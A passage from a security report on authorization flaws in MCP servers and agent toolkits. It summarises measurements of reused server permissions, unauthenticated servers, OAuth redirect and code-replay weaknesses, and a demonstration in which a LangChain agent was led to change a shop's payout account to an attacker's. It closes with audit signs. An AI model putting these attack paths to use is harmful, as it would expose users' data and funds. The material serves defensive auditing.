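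Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, studied what they call caller identity confusion, in which a server gets permission while serving one caller and then uses it for others. For example, some servers log in to the workplace chat service Slack with a powerful token when they start. Anyone who can reach such a server can then read or post messages through it without stealing a password. The session test in the table also applies here, with the server's stored permission in place of the session.

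They analysed the source code of 6,137 MCP server projects written in Python or JavaScript and its relative TypeScript:

1. Their program found the point in the code where a request to use a tool starts to take effect.
2. It followed the code from there to any sensitive operation, such as writing a file, and looked for a check that applied to the current caller.
3. Where the code contained a check but its effect was unclear, the program ran the server and called the tool to see whether the call succeeded.

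The program flagged 2,846 projects, or 46.4%. The published breakdown lists another 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Excluding those 737, the program flagged 53% of projects.

Both figures include faults other than reused permission. In 1,279 of the flagged projects, at least some of the code had no check, which is a simpler fault. Another 242 kept the result of an earlier check, and 1,639 relied on stored state or partial checks that might not cover every call. Some projects are in more than one of these groups, so between 1,639 and 1,881 projects, or 27% to 31% of the sample, had a reused or partial check.

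These rates are for published code, not running services. About 85% of the projects had 50 or fewer stars on GitHub, so many may have few users. But popular projects did no better. The program flagged about two-thirds of the classified projects with over 1,000 stars. The harm also depends on who can reach the server. If it runs on one person's laptop and accepts requests only from her own software, reusing her permission may be harmless.

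For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 28,715 candidates from search engines that index internet-connected machines, sent each one MCP's opening message, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the servers without authentication that they sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal customer records.

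They then tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in each. On 114 of them, anyone could register a program and choose where the server sent a user's authorisation code, which the program exchanges for a token. An attacker who persuades a user to complete the login can collect the code and obtain a valid token, so later identity checks pass. Six servers accepted the same code more than once. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, MCP sessions have no built-in protection against such replays. The 119 servers weren't a random sample, because the researchers needed ones that offered automatic registration and let them complete a login.

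In the most recent of these measurements, from July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 640 live servers and tested 414, of which 91.8% lacked OAuth. That is much higher than the roughly 70% in Zhou and colleagues' survey, but Padilla did not test servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error. A server without OAuth may still require a key. In the one scan that counted servers that let callers use tools without any credential, there were 106 out of 464 (23%). Three days later, 193 of those 464 were unreachable, so figures like these go out of date quickly.

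A server without authentication admits everyone, which is a different fault from admitting a known agent and then accepting its requests without checking that they are authorised. None of the three studies measured how many services accept requests outside the agent's delegation. Measuring that would require knowing what each principal had delegated, which an external scan can't reveal.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer limit which tools the agent can use, but by default none checks whether the particular account or amount is permitted before calling the tool. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's. Developers can add their own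 checks, and Stripe's servers may apply others that the public code doesn't show. Still, a payments service shouldn't assume that the agent's software has checked the values it sends.

### Signs in ordinary operation

One sign of the fault is visible without any tests: a single credential used for many unrelated jobs. If agents use the same key to enter invoices, export payroll records and change supplier details, the service probably isn't limiting that key to any one task. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. An auditor can list the agents and kinds of action behind each credential over the past month, and check the credentials with the longest lists first.

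Another sign is that every refusal happens at login. Agents make mistakes and delegations lapse, so a busy service that checks each action should sometimes refuse a request from an agent it has already admitted. If it has handled thousands of these requests without refusing any, the agents may have been unusually careful, or the service may not be checking. The €501 payment would help to show which. Otsuka and colleagues describe this lack of checking in MCP, where an agent that authenticates to a server gains access to every tool on it.

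A third sign is a log that records the reasons for refusals but marks allowed requests only as "success". The auditor can pick 20 completed payments at random and ask the staff to find the delegation that covered each one. If they can show only that the token was valid, there is no evidence that the service checked anything else. The staff may also fail to find a delegation because the records are scattered. Otsuka and colleagues note that MCP tools often keep separate logs, with nothing to connect a user's request to the calls that followed.

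Adding a new function is another way to test for the confusion. Suppose the payments service adds a button that exports every supplier's bank details. If the bookkeeping agent can use it on the first day without anyone changing the agent's delegation, the service is allowing whatever its rules don't mention.
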